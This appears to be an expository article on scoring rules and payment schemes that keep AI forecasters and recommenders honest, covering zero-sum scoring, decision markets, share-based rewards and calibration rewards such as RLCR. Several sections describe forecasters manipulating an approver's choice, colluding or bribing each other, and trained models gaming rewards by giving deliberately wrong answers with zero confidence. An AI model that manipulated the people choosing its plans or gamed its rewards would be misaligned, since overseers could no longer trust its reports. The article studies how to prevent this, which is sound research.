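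Forecasters need not report honestly on rejected plans, but their reports can't be too far off. Suppose forecaster 1 reports 0 for B. Forecaster 2 can then report 0.51 for B and get it chosen. It expects to gain 0.09 from its rival's error and lose about 0.04 from its own, a net gain of about 0.05. Forecaster 1 can prevent this only by reporting at least 0.1 for B.

An approver that wants accurate forecasts for the other plans too could carry out whichever plan the forecasters disagree about. In theory this makes every forecast honest, but a small error by any forecaster could then lead the approver to carry out a terrible plan. It is safer to choose at random from only the plans the approver would accept if it knew the truth. Hudson proves that zero-sum scoring then strictly rewards honesty about all of these plans, so this approver, unlike Chen and colleagues', never has to risk carrying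 out a disastrous plan.

Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all results and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can give these guarantees. The approver can also pay forecasters a fixed fee, which they may need because they otherwise earn nothing on average. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

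The plans also need to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but decides what to order later. A forecaster could still steer the diner's order, for instance toward a cheap dish. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this, but the list would be long. The approver can shorten the work by splitting the options into two groups, asking for forecasts of what will happen if it continues with each, keeping the better group, and repeating. Ten such comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

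### A small test in training

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions. Each action could lead to any of eight results, with probabilities that depended on eight features of the situation. A simulated approver was more likely to choose actions that looked better to it, but it could choose any of them. Training adjusted the forecasts partly according to how they affected the approver's choice, so training on ordinary scores directly rewarded manipulating the approver.

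These networks learned to do so. They became the most accurate about whichever action the approver chose, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the approver's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the approver's results kept improving and ended significantly higher.

In one version of zero-sum scoring, a network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In another, the researcher randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. The two versions performed about equally well when used to train a network from scratch.

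A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum scoring with two different forecasts eliminated the behavior faster and more completely than removing the reward for it. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the reward, as expected, because the training signals are nearly identical. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate forecaster gains when the approver tries the action the two forecasters disagree about.

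The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or added more forecasters. But both forecasts always came from one network, so the experiments tested only small differences in information between forecasters.

### When forecasters know different things

Larger differences between the forecasters can bring back the original problem. Suppose forecaster 2 knows nothing and reports 0.5 for every option, while forecaster 1 knows each option's true chance $p$. If forecaster 1 is honest about the chosen option, it expects a score of $(0.5-p)^2$, which is 0 for plan A, 0.04 for plan B and 0.09 for the status quo. These scores differ by the same amounts as a lone forecaster's. If the approver averages the forecasts, forecaster 1 does best by reporting 0.1 for both plans and 0.2 for the status quo. The averages are then 0.3, 0.3 and 0.35, so the approver keeps the status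 quo.

The optimistic rule prevents this lie, but it also makes the approver believe forecaster 2's figure of 0.5 for every option, so A no longer looks better than the others.

Under the optimistic rule, a forecaster can also exploit a rival's partial ignorance. Suppose forecaster 2 underestimates both plans, reporting 0.3 for A and 0 for B. If forecaster 1 is honest, the approver carries out A and forecaster 1 expects to gain 0.04. If forecaster 1 instead claims 0.3 for A and 0.31 for B, the approver carries out B and forecaster 1 expects to gain 0.09. Forecaster 1 gains most from the plan its rival underestimates most, so it hides what it knows about A, the better plan, and the approver loses 0.2.

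Using two copies of one model as forecasters gives both the same information, but copies that always make the same report score zero whether it is true or false. Each copy has an incentive to be honest only if it treats the other's report as fixed. Hudson's training kept the other report fixed by freezing the copy that made it, but a capable model might reason that its copy will make the same report it does.

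### Can the forecasters collude?

Two forecasters who care only about their scores have no reason to collude, because no agreement can raise their combined score above zero. However, a joint lie doesn't lower that total either, so they might collude if both had another reason to want plan B.

Two forecasters who both want B carried out couldn't easily arrange it by exaggerating B. If both claimed 0.51 for B, either one could switch to the honest 0.3, still get B, and gain about 0.04 from the other. An agreement to understate A works better. If both report 0.29 for A and the honest 0.3 for B, the approver carries out B and both score zero. A forecaster who broke the agreement by reporting 0.5 for A would gain 0.044 but lose its chance at B, so the agreement holds if each forecaster privately gains more than 0.044 from B. Multiplying all scores by 10 would raise this threshold to 0.44, but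 forecasters who meet repeatedly might also punish each other for breaking the agreement.

### Getting a second opinion

Hudson's theorem takes the list of possible results as given, but a forecaster can also mislead by leaving out detail, as in the example of replacing an old software system. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* extends competition between forecasters to this problem.

In its *second opinion mechanism*, the first forecaster groups the possible results into categories, and the second may split them further. Each report has a simplicity between 0 and 1. The first forecaster earns twice the simplicity of its own report minus the simplicity of the second report, and the second forecaster loses the same amount. If the extra detail changes the approver's decision, the first also pays the second 4, which is more than it could gain from simplicity.

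In the software example, a first forecaster who reports only the total chance of failure would lead the approver to install the new system. The second forecaster would then split failures into minor and major ones, so the approver would keep the old system and the first forecaster would lose 4. The first forecaster does better by separating the two kinds of failure itself. It can still group "exceeds target" with "meets target", because separating those wouldn't change the decision. The mechanism can also be combined with zero-sum scores for the forecasts themselves, but it still assumes that both forecasters have the same beliefs.

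The paper tests whether models can learn to leave out only unimportant detail. In one experiment, a network chose which pixels of a handwritten digit to reveal to a judge. After training, it revealed 34.9 pixels on average, and the judge still identified more than 98.5 percent of the digits.

In another experiment, Claude Opus 5 proposed tests to help a judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better without seeing their code. When simply asked for tests, Opus proposed nearly 14 on average. Insisting on a few relevant tests cut the number to just under 2 but made the judge less accurate. Explaining the mechanism to Opus and asking it to maximize its score produced fewer tests and more accurate judgments than the ordinary prompts. The researchers ran only the first turn, so no second model looked for omissions.

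They also trained eight open models with a version of the mechanism. The number of tests fell for six of them, and the judge's accuracy dropped significantly for only one. These results suggest models can respond to the incentive to be brief without hiding what matters. The experiment didn't test whether models forecast honestly when the approver will see the result of only one plan.

### One system recommends and another forecasts

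A simpler repair is to use separate systems to recommend plans and forecast their results. The recommender names a plan and receives a fixed share of the outcome. After the approver commits to that plan, the forecaster predicts its result and receives an ordinary accuracy score.

With a 10 percent share, the recommender's expected payment is 0.05 under plan A, 0.03 under plan B and 0.02 under the status quo, so it recommends A. The forecaster can't change that choice, so its best report is 0.5. The recommender's share must also pay out if the status quo is kept, like any common share.

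Unlike zero-sum scoring, this works when the two systems know different things. If the forecaster wrongly believes A's chance is 0.4, it loses 0.01 on average, but the approver still carries out A. The forecaster's ignorance gives the recommender no reason to lie.

The recommender should speak before the forecaster. If the forecaster spoke first, the recommender could use its forecasts, but the forecaster would again influence the choice. It could use the same lie as before to make the status quo look best. A sincere recommender who believed the lie would recommend the status quo, and the recommender would lose 0.03 and the approver 0.3.

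The approver also can't use the forecast to veto the recommendation. If the forecaster is scored on the status quo after a veto, it can get a higher score by understating plan A's chance of success. If it earns nothing after a veto, it has a reason to overstate the chances of bad plans. Suppose the recommender mistakenly proposes a plan with a 0.1 chance of success. The forecaster could report 0.21, just enough to beat the status quo, and still expect a score of about 0.90.

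The forecast therefore helps the approver prepare for the result but not choose the plan. If the forecaster knows that a hidden flaw has reduced A's chance to 0.1, it will honestly say so, but only after the approver has committed to A. The approver then gets a 0.1 chance instead of the 0.3 it could have had from B.

The two systems must also not share their rewards. Switching from A to the status quo would raise the forecaster's expected score by 0.09 and lower the recommender's reward by only 0.03, so the forecaster could bribe the recommender to switch and still gain. A single model trained on the sum of both rewards would make the same switch without a bribe. Cutting the forecaster's reward to a tenth removes this incentive in the example, because the forecaster's gain falls to 0.009, which is less than the recommender's loss.

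Finally, paying the recommender brings back the need to measure how good each result is. Hudson adds that some outcomes could change the approver's values or its ability to report them. Zero-sum scoring avoids this because the approver only has to compare forecasts. It also lets the approver rank plans in ways that a simple share can't reward, such as rejecting any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of disaster.

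| Repair | What it requires | What it guarantees in theory |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice with reweighted scores | Every plan has some chance, and the approver obeys the draw | Honest forecasts for all plans, but sometimes a worse plan |
| Zero-sum scoring | At least two forecasters with the same information, each treating the others' reports as fixed | The best plan and an honest forecast for it |
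| Separate roles | Results that the approver can value, and a commitment to the recommended plan before the forecast | The plan that the recommender believes is best, and the forecaster's honest forecast for it |

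## Rules that combine a share with an accuracy score

If one system recommends a plan and another forecasts its outcome, the accuracy score doesn't influence the choice of plan. A single adviser can also do both jobs honestly if the approver combines a share of the outcome with an accuracy score in the right proportions.

Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule does this for plans that either succeed or fail. The adviser recommends a plan and states a probability $q$ that it will succeed. The approver carries out the plan and then pays

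$$1-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ if it succeeds}, \qquad -q^2 \ \text{ if it fails}.$$

The first payment equals $2q-q^2$. The adviser therefore pays $q^2$ whether or not the plan succeeds, and receives $2q$ if it does. This is the same as paying a total of $q^2$ for $2q$ shares that each pay 1 on success and nothing on failure.

If the true chance of success is $p$, the adviser expects

$$2qp-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

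The last term is the same penalty for misreporting as in the Brier score, so honesty is optimal. An honest adviser expects $p^2$, which rises with the plan's chance of success:

| Choice | Chance of success | Shares bought | Total price | Expected pay if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plan B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Status quo | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

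Under the combined rule, the adviser ranks the choices in the same order as the approver. With the ordinary Brier score, a lone forecaster gained 0.09 by understating both plans' chances of success so that the approver kept the status quo. The same lie would lower its payoff by 0.21 under this rule.

Like a common share, the rule must also pay on the status quo. The approver can scale down all the payments, or add a fixed fee so that the adviser never owes money.

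### How large the share must be

The ordinary Brier score can also be written as a purchase of shares. With $x$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure,

$$1-(r-x)^2=(1-r^2)+(2r-1)\,x.$$

A forecaster who reports $r$ therefore holds $2r-1$ shares, which is negative when $r$ is below 0.5. A forecaster who reports 0.2 for the status quo holds $-0.6$ shares. It has in effect sold the outcome short, so it earns 0.6 more if the status quo fails than if it succeeds. The asymmetric rule adds one share to every position, so the forecaster holds $2r$ shares, which is never negative.

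Other proportions work too. Suppose the approver gives the adviser one share and subtracts $k$ times the squared error. The adviser then holds $1+k(2q-1)$ shares. This falls to $1-k$ when it reports $q=0$, so $k$ can't be more than 1, or the holding would become negative. An approver who offers a 10 percent share can give the squared-error penalty a weight of at most 0.1.

A theorem in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) explains why counting shares works. It covers any payment whose expected value is linear in the true probabilities, which includes scoring rules, auctions and payments for advice. If honesty is optimal, the honest adviser's expected pay is a convex function of its beliefs, and the slope of that function is the number of shares it in effect holds. For the Brier score, the function is $1-p(1-p)$ and the slope is $2p-1$. For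 the asymmetric rule, they are $p^2$ and $2p$. The adviser prefers better plans at every value of $p$ only if the slope is never negative.

### Every honest rule gives or sells shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this to outcomes with any number of possible values. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every proper decision scoring rule for a single expert amounts to giving or selling shares in the approver's outcome to the expert. A fixed share rewards the expert for recommending the best plan, but not for saying how good it is.

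To learn the plan's expected value as well, the approver offers more shares at rising prices. The expert keeps buying until the next share would cost more than it expects the share to pay, so the approver can infer the expected value from the price at which the expert stops. Under the asymmetric rule, the price of the next share is half the number already bought. An expert that recommends plan A stops after one share, when the next would cost 0.5.

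The prices must be the same whichever plan the expert recommends. If shares in plan B were cheaper, the expert could profit from recommending B even when A was better.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that such a rule can strictly reward the expert for reporting the recommended plan's expected value, but no other fact about its results, such as its risk or the probability of one particular result. They illustrate the difficulty with a version of the Brier score that covers several possible results and gives 1 for a correct forecast made with certainty. Suppose a project can end in ten ways. The best plan makes all ten equally likely, while another plan always leads to the same bad result. An honest forecaster expects a score of 0.1 if the approver carries out the best plan and 1 if it carries out the bad one.

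Adding a large enough share solved this problem when there were only two possible results, but it doesn't when there are more. Suppose plan C always yields 0.5 and plan D yields 0 or 1.02 with equal chances, so D is better by 0.01 on average. An honest forecaster gets a Brier score of 1 for C and 0.5 for D. An expert with one full share would therefore recommend C if the score had a weight of more than 0.02. A smaller weight would work here but fail for two plans whose average yields were closer still.

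No cleverer formula can help, as a short argument shows. If we change plan D to yield 0 or 1, and add a plan E that yields 0.5 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, all three plans have an expected value of 0.5. An honest expert must expect the same pay, $w$, for each plan. Otherwise it would recommend the best-paid one even when another was slightly better.

Plan E is an even mixture of C and D. If an expert describes a plan as having E's risks and the plan really is E, the expert's expected payment is the average of what that description would earn under C and under D, which is $w$. The description can't earn more than $w$ under either C or D, because honesty has to be optimal there too, so it must earn exactly $w$ under both. An expert who recommends the perfectly safe plan C therefore loses nothing by describing it as being as risky as E.

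An approver who cares about risk can include it in the measure of value that the expert gets a share of, for example by counting a disaster as a large loss. This gives the expert a reason to avoid disasters, but the approver still learns only one number about the plan. The rule must also pay the same for any two results that the approver values equally.

### The same formula in language-model training

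Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding them with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives a model no reason to admit that it is guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a reward called *RLCR*, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ that the answer is correct. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its confidence. If $x$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then $x^2=x$, and the reward is

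$$x-(q-x)^2 \;=\; x-q^2+2qx-x^2 \;=\; 2qx-q^2.$$

This is Othman and Sandholm's rule applied to an answer instead of a plan. Damani and colleagues prove that the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's true chance of being correct.

Their proof also shows which other accuracy scores would work. For every reported probability $p$, the reward for a correct answer must be at least the penalty for being right minus the penalty for being wrong. With squared error, this difference is $(1-p)^2-p^2=1-2p$, which is never more than 1. With the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no fixed reward can cover it for every $p$. In terms of shares, a model that reports 1 percent under the logarithmic score has a short position of about 4.6 shares, and one that reports 0.01 percent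 has a short position of about 9.2.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the logarithmic penalty. A model with 50 percent confidence in its best answer has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0.

Damani and colleagues tested this with a prediction game. They showed the model up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and asked it to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic version, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was zero. Under RLCR, it kept making real predictions and was right 34.4 percent of the time.

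Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on two kinds of question. One set came from HotpotQA, whose questions require the reader to combine facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The other set consisted of math problems. They measured *calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the fraction that were correct:

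| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Math | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from the reward, not from asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Asking the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness to analyze its doubts before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

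The RLCR model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 1.

The researchers also came close to separating the recommender from the forecaster by training one model only for correctness and a second to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This pair had a calibration error of 0.07 on HotpotQA and matched RLCR's 0.10 on math. It did somewhat worse than RLCR on unfamiliar questions and required running two models. A single model with the combined reward can therefore do about as well as two specialists, at least when someone can check every answer.

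### What later experiments found

Other researchers have found a larger cost in accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, compared the two rewards on six sets of math problems, including some from difficult competitions:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
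| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-8B, trained on a stronger model's answers | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The theorem identifies the best behavior but doesn't guarantee that training will find it, so the Llama model's loss of more than seven points doesn't contradict it. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They prove that when a model is overconfident but its more confident answers are still more often correct, the adjustments that raise its accuracy fastest also tend to worsen its calibration. The two parts of the reward therefore favor conflicting adjustments during training, even though the same behavior is best for both.

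They have the model write its answer first and its confidence afterward, and reward each part separately, so the confidence score doesn't affect how the model learns to answer. On five sets of math problems, Qwen3-8B trained this way was as accurate as when rewarded for correctness alone, and beat RLCR by 4.3 percent. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also separates the two rewards for long factual texts, because adding a squared-error term to the reward for factual accuracy had led to overconfident predictions.

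Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, studied what happens when the accuracy score has too much weight. With a weight of 2 on the squared error, an honest model expects

$$p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. On such questions, the model does better to give a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence of 0. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. Its accuracy depended on the weight and on the difficulty of the question:

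| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared-error penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double weight, the model lost the largest fraction of its correct answers on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On one set of math problems, the double weight reduced accuracy to almost nothing, but on another it made hardly any difference. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5 percent. If one model fails to exploit a reward on one set of questions, an approver still can't conclude that the reward is safe.

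Tan and colleagues also describe every pair of payments, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers, that encourages effort and honesty. Their conditions are the share-selling conditions in another form. The gap between the two payments, which is the number of shares, must never be negative or shrink as the stated confidence rises. The model must also buy each additional share at a price equal to the confidence it states at that point.

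Within these limits, the approver can choose the prices at which it sells the most shares. Selling more shares at low prices penalizes a small overstatement less than an understatement of the same size. Honesty is still optimal, but models trained on such schedules tended to be more overconfident than models trained on schedules that sell more at high prices. A developer can therefore choose whether an imperfectly trained model will tend to overstate or understate.

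*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, which is closer to the situation of a proposer with several plans. The model gives three different answers with a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average squared error of those confidences. On a medical task where several diagnoses could be correct, it found more of the correct ones than a single-answer model did in three attempts. Its first diagnosis was correct less often, 43 percent of the time compared with 55 percent, but its confidence in that diagnosis was at least as well calibrated.

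On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the calibration error was 0.31 for the first of the model's three answers and 0.13 for the single-answer model. The three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the correct answer was usually not among the three. This training checks all three answers against the correct ones, so the model can't gain by misreporting its confidence in an untested answer. An approver choosing among real plans lacks this protection, because the rejected plans are never tested.

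### Rivals who get paid only if chosen

The combined rule keeps a lone adviser honest because the adviser gets paid whatever the approver chooses. Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme for several experts keeps this feature. That feature is lost if each proposer reports only on its own plan, the approver carries out the plan with the highest reported chance of success, and only the winner gets paid by the combined rule.

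If B's proposer claims $q$ and wins, it expects

$$2(0.3)q-q^2=q(0.6-q),$$

which is positive for any claim below 0.6. The limit is twice B's true chance because $2q$ shares for $q^2$ cost $q/2$ each on average. If A's proposer honestly reports 0.5, B's proposer can win by claiming 0.51 and expects to gain about 0.046. The approver loses 0.2.

A's proposer can prevent this by claiming 0.6, which leaves B's proposer no profitable way to outbid it. A's proposer gives up little by doing this, since its expected pay falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. The approver then carries out the right plan, but the forecast overstates the plan's chance of success by 0.1.

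The approver can't correct the forecast by discounting it, because the 0.6 figure depends on B's chance of success, not A's. A's proposer would make the same claim if its plan's chance were anywhere from just above 0.3 to 0.6. Reporting honestly is its best strategy only if its plan is at least twice as likely to succeed as B.

When both plans are more likely to succeed than to fail, the approver also can't tell which is better. Suppose their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.6. The weaker plan's proposer could profit from any claim below 1.2, but a probability can't be more than 1, so both proposers claim 1. If chosen, the stronger plan's proposer expects to earn 0.8 and the weaker plan's 0.2, so neither has a reason to claim less. If the approver picks between the identical forecasts at random, the chance of success is 0.75 instead of 0.9.

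A lone proposer has the same incentive if it gets nothing when the approver keeps the status quo. If its plan has a 0.15 chance of success, it can claim 0.21 to beat the status quo's 0.2, and expects to gain about 0.019.

The approver can reduce the exaggeration by paying only for improvement on a starting figure. Suppose it subtracts whatever a report of 0.2, the status quo's chance, would have earned. A winning proposer whose plan has a chance $p$ then expects

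$$(p-0.2)^2-(q-p)^2.$$

B's proposer can no longer profit from claiming more than 0.4, so A's proposer can win with an honest claim of 0.5. No proposer can profit from displacing the status quo with a worse plan, because the proposer would have to claim more than 0.2. But for the plans with chances of 0.9 and 0.6, the weaker plan's proposer still profits from any claim below 1, so the stronger plan's proposer has to claim 1 to be sure of winning.

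Like the auction, this repair works only if the approver chooses by the reported figures. If B's proposer could report an honest 0.3 and still persuade the approver to choose B, it would expect to gain 0.01, or 0.09 without the starting figure.

Developers can avoid the problem in training by scoring every answer, including those they would not have chosen. Damani and colleagues had their trained model answer each question several times, then weighted each answer's vote by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. Training had not rewarded the model for inflating its confidence to win the vote, because it scored each answer whether or not that answer would have won.

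### Exaggeration in a decision market

A decision market also pays traders for improving on a starting figure, the current price. Othman and Sandholm proved that traders can still profit from exaggerating if the approver always carries out the plan with the highest price. This holds for every scoring rule that strictly rewards accurate prices, including their asymmetric one.

In their example, two plans have true chances of success of 0.8 and 0.75, and the market prices are 0.8 and 0.2. A trader who knows the true chances and is honest would raise the second price to 0.75. The approver would still carry out the first plan, so the market would cancel the trade and the trader would earn nothing. If the trader instead raises the second price to just above 0.8, the approver carries out the second plan. With payments at half the scale used above, so that a report of $q$ buys $q$ shares for $q^2/2$,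 the trader expects about

$$\tfrac12\left[(0.75-0.2)^2-(0.8-0.75)^2\right]=0.15.$$

The approver loses 0.05. A lone adviser under the asymmetric rule earns more when the approver carries out a better plan, but a trader earns more when the approver carries out a plan whose price was further from the truth. The second plan's price was wrong by 0.55, while the first plan's was already correct.

A later trader who also knows the true chances has no reason to undo the exaggeration. Suppose the prices are now 0.80 and 0.81. If the later trader returns the second price to 0.75, the approver carries out the first plan, and the trader earns nothing because it didn't change that plan's price. The trader can profit from correcting the second price to 0.75 only by keeping the second plan priced above the first, for example by lowering the first plan's price to 0.70. The trader then expects to earn about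 0.002, and the approver still carries out the worse plan.

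## What each scheme pays a proposer to look for

The proposers in the examples so far already had their plans, and the approver only had to get them to report honestly. Chen and colleagues similarly assume, for simplicity, that experts already hold their beliefs, and ignore what it would take to learn more. But an approver usually also wants proposers to work to find better plans, and a scheme that makes them honest may give them no reason to look for one.

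### Accuracy scores and the choice of plan

Suppose a proposer knows plans A and B but may submit only one, with a forecast. The approver chooses at random and reweights the scores, so the proposer gains nothing by influencing the decision and does best by forecasting honestly. But its expected score is 0.75 for A and 0.79 for B, so it submits B, and the approver never learns of A, the better plan.

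An accuracy score can even penalize improving a plan. If the proposer found a way to raise B's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, its expected score would fall from 0.79 to 0.75, so it would ignore the improvement even if making it took no effort. To score higher than before, it would have to raise the chance above 0.7. Making the plan certain to fail would be easier and would earn a score of 1.

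Zero-sum scoring, which *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* also describes, removes this pull toward predictable plans. Two honest forecasters with the same information each expect a score of 0, whether they report on A or on B. But they still expect 0 after one of them improves B from 0.3 to 0.5, so neither would spend anything to improve it.

A forecaster can still profit by knowing something its rival doesn't. Suppose the rival reports 0.5 for any unfamiliar plan. A proposer who knows each plan's true chance of success expects 0.04 from submitting B and 0.16 from a plan with a chance of 0.1 or 0.9, so it has a reason to look for plans that its rival misjudges, whether they are good or bad.

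### What a share pays for a better plan

Now suppose a proposer can raise its plan's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5 at a cost of $c$. If the approver is sure to use the plan and pays a share $s$ of the outcome, the search raises the proposer's expected pay from $0.3s$ to $0.5s$. The proposer therefore searches if

$$0.2s>c.$$

With a 10 percent share, the proposer searches only if the cost $c$ is below 0.02. The two sides together gain from a search whenever $c$ is below 0.2, so many worthwhile searches don't happen.

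When there is a rival, the kind of share affects how much a proposer will spend on search. Suppose the rival's plan has a 0.4 chance and the approver picks the better plan. Under a share if chosen, the search raises the proposer's expected pay from nothing to $0.5s$, although the approver gains only 0.1. A proposer with a 50 percent share would therefore spend up to 0.25 on a search that gains the approver 0.1. Under a common share, the proposer already expects $0.4s$ from the rival's plan, so the search adds only $0.1s$, its share of the approver's gain.

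A common share also gives proposers a reason to leave the search to others. Suppose two proposers each have a plan with a 0.3 chance of success and can each raise it to 0.5 by searching. If the share is $s$, searching raises a proposer's expected pay by $0.2s$ when the other doesn't search, and by nothing when the other does. With a 10 percent share and a search cost of 0.01, one proposer searching while the other waits is an equilibrium. If they can't agree on who should search, they may instead each search half the time, which is also an equilibrium, and then nobody searches a quarter of the time. With five such proposers, each searches less often, and the chance that nobody searches rises to 42 percent.

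If each proposer earned a share of the outcome only when its plan was chosen, both would search for a better plan, because either would lose to a rival that had found one. The approver would be sure to get a better plan, but both proposers would do the same work.

The second-price auction gives the same reward for searching as a common share. A proposer who alone improves its plan bids 0.5, pays the rival's 0.3, and gains $0.2s$. If both improve, both bid 0.5 and neither makes a profit. The auction costs the approver less than common shares do, so the approver can afford to sell a larger fraction. If the approver sells the whole outcome, a proposer whose rival isn't searching will search whenever the cost is below 0.2, which is exactly when the search is worthwhile. But the approver then receives only the rival's bid of 0.3, so the proposer keeps the whole improvement.

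### Paying for research

A proposer can also work to learn how good a plan is, without changing it. *Optimal Forecasting Incentives* (Osband, 1989) studies a forecaster who can make an estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision. The planner cannot check the cost or the precision, and wants to minimize the total of planning losses and payments. Osband found that having forecasters compete tends to be much more valuable than getting them to reveal their expertise through their choice of contract.

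An accuracy score rewards research because an honest forecaster's expected pay, the curve $G(p)$, bends upward. Suppose a plan appears to have a 0.5 chance of success, and research would show whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.7. The forecaster expects a Brier payment of 0.75 without the research and 0.79 with it, whichever chance it finds, so the research raises its expected pay by 0.04.

Some scores pay more than the Brier score for the same research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) considers a forecaster who either does the research or doesn't, and a score that must stay between 0 and 1. When the forecast is a single number, the score that most rewards research has a V-shaped $G$, with its lowest point at the forecaster's initial belief. In this example, that score pays 1 for correctly guessing whether the plan will succeed. Research raises the expected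 payment from 0.5 to 0.7, five times the increase under the Brier score.

But this score also strengthens the proposer's preference for predictable plans. If the proposer chooses which plan to submit, it now expects a score of 0.5 from A and 0.7 from B, a gap of 0.2 compared with 0.04 under the Brier score.

Li, Hartline and colleagues show that when a forecast covers several questions, letting the forecaster choose which answer is scored can reward research far more than averaging the scores. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions about a plan, all at even odds, and research has a one in ten chance of settling each. If the approver pays the average score, the research is worth 0.05 to the forecaster. If the forecaster picks the question to be scored on after doing the research, the research is worth about 0.33, because it will probably have settled at least one question.

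Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studied research that a forecaster can do in small steps. The forecaster must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin, and can flip the same coin today as often as it likes, at a cost of $c$ per flip. At first, every possible bias is equally likely. If the coin's chance of heads is $p$ and flips are cheap, the forecaster stops after about

$$n\approx\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

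flips, where $G''(p)$ measures how sharply the curve bends at $p$. For the Brier score, $G''$ is 2. If $p$ is 0.5 and each flip costs 0.0001, the forecaster flips about 50 times. Making flips a hundred times cheaper only raises this to about 500, because each flip teaches the forecaster less than the one before. A V-shaped score would work badly here, since the forecaster would stop once more flips were unlikely to change its guess.

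To compare scores fairly, Neyman scaled each one so that a forecaster who knows nothing earns 0 and one who knows the coin's bias earns 1 on average. When flips are very cheap, the logarithmic score leaves an average squared error about 2 percent above the lowest possible, and the Brier score about 12 percent above it. An approver could make up the Brier score's shortfall by raising the stakes about 25 percent, so the choice of score matters less than the amount at stake. The Brier score is close to optimal for an approver who mainly wants to avoid very large errors.

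### Research that changes the decision

These scores reward a proposer for learning about a plan even if the approver would carry it out regardless. A share of the outcome pays only for research that leads to a better choice. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that fixed shares are the only payments that reward an honest recommendation and never make an expert prefer useless research to useful research.

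For example, take a lone adviser under the rule that combines a share with an accuracy score, which pays $p^2$ on average for an honest report. The adviser has time for one study:

| What the study would show | Approver's gain | Adviser's gain, combined rule | Adviser's gain, fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether A's chance is 0.35 or 0.65 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Whether B's chance is 0.06 or 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.0208 | $0.02s$ |

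The two possibilities in each study are equally likely. The first study can't change the decision, because A is better than B either way. The second would lead the approver to switch to B half the time. The combined rule pays slightly more for the first, so the adviser would choose the useless study.

### How large a share to offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the approver doesn't know what each expert could find out or what that would cost, and it can't check the experts' effort or reports. The experts do know one another's options and costs. The approver wants to limit its *regret*, the gap between what it ends up with after paying the experts and what it could have had by choosing the best research itself and paying only what that research costs.

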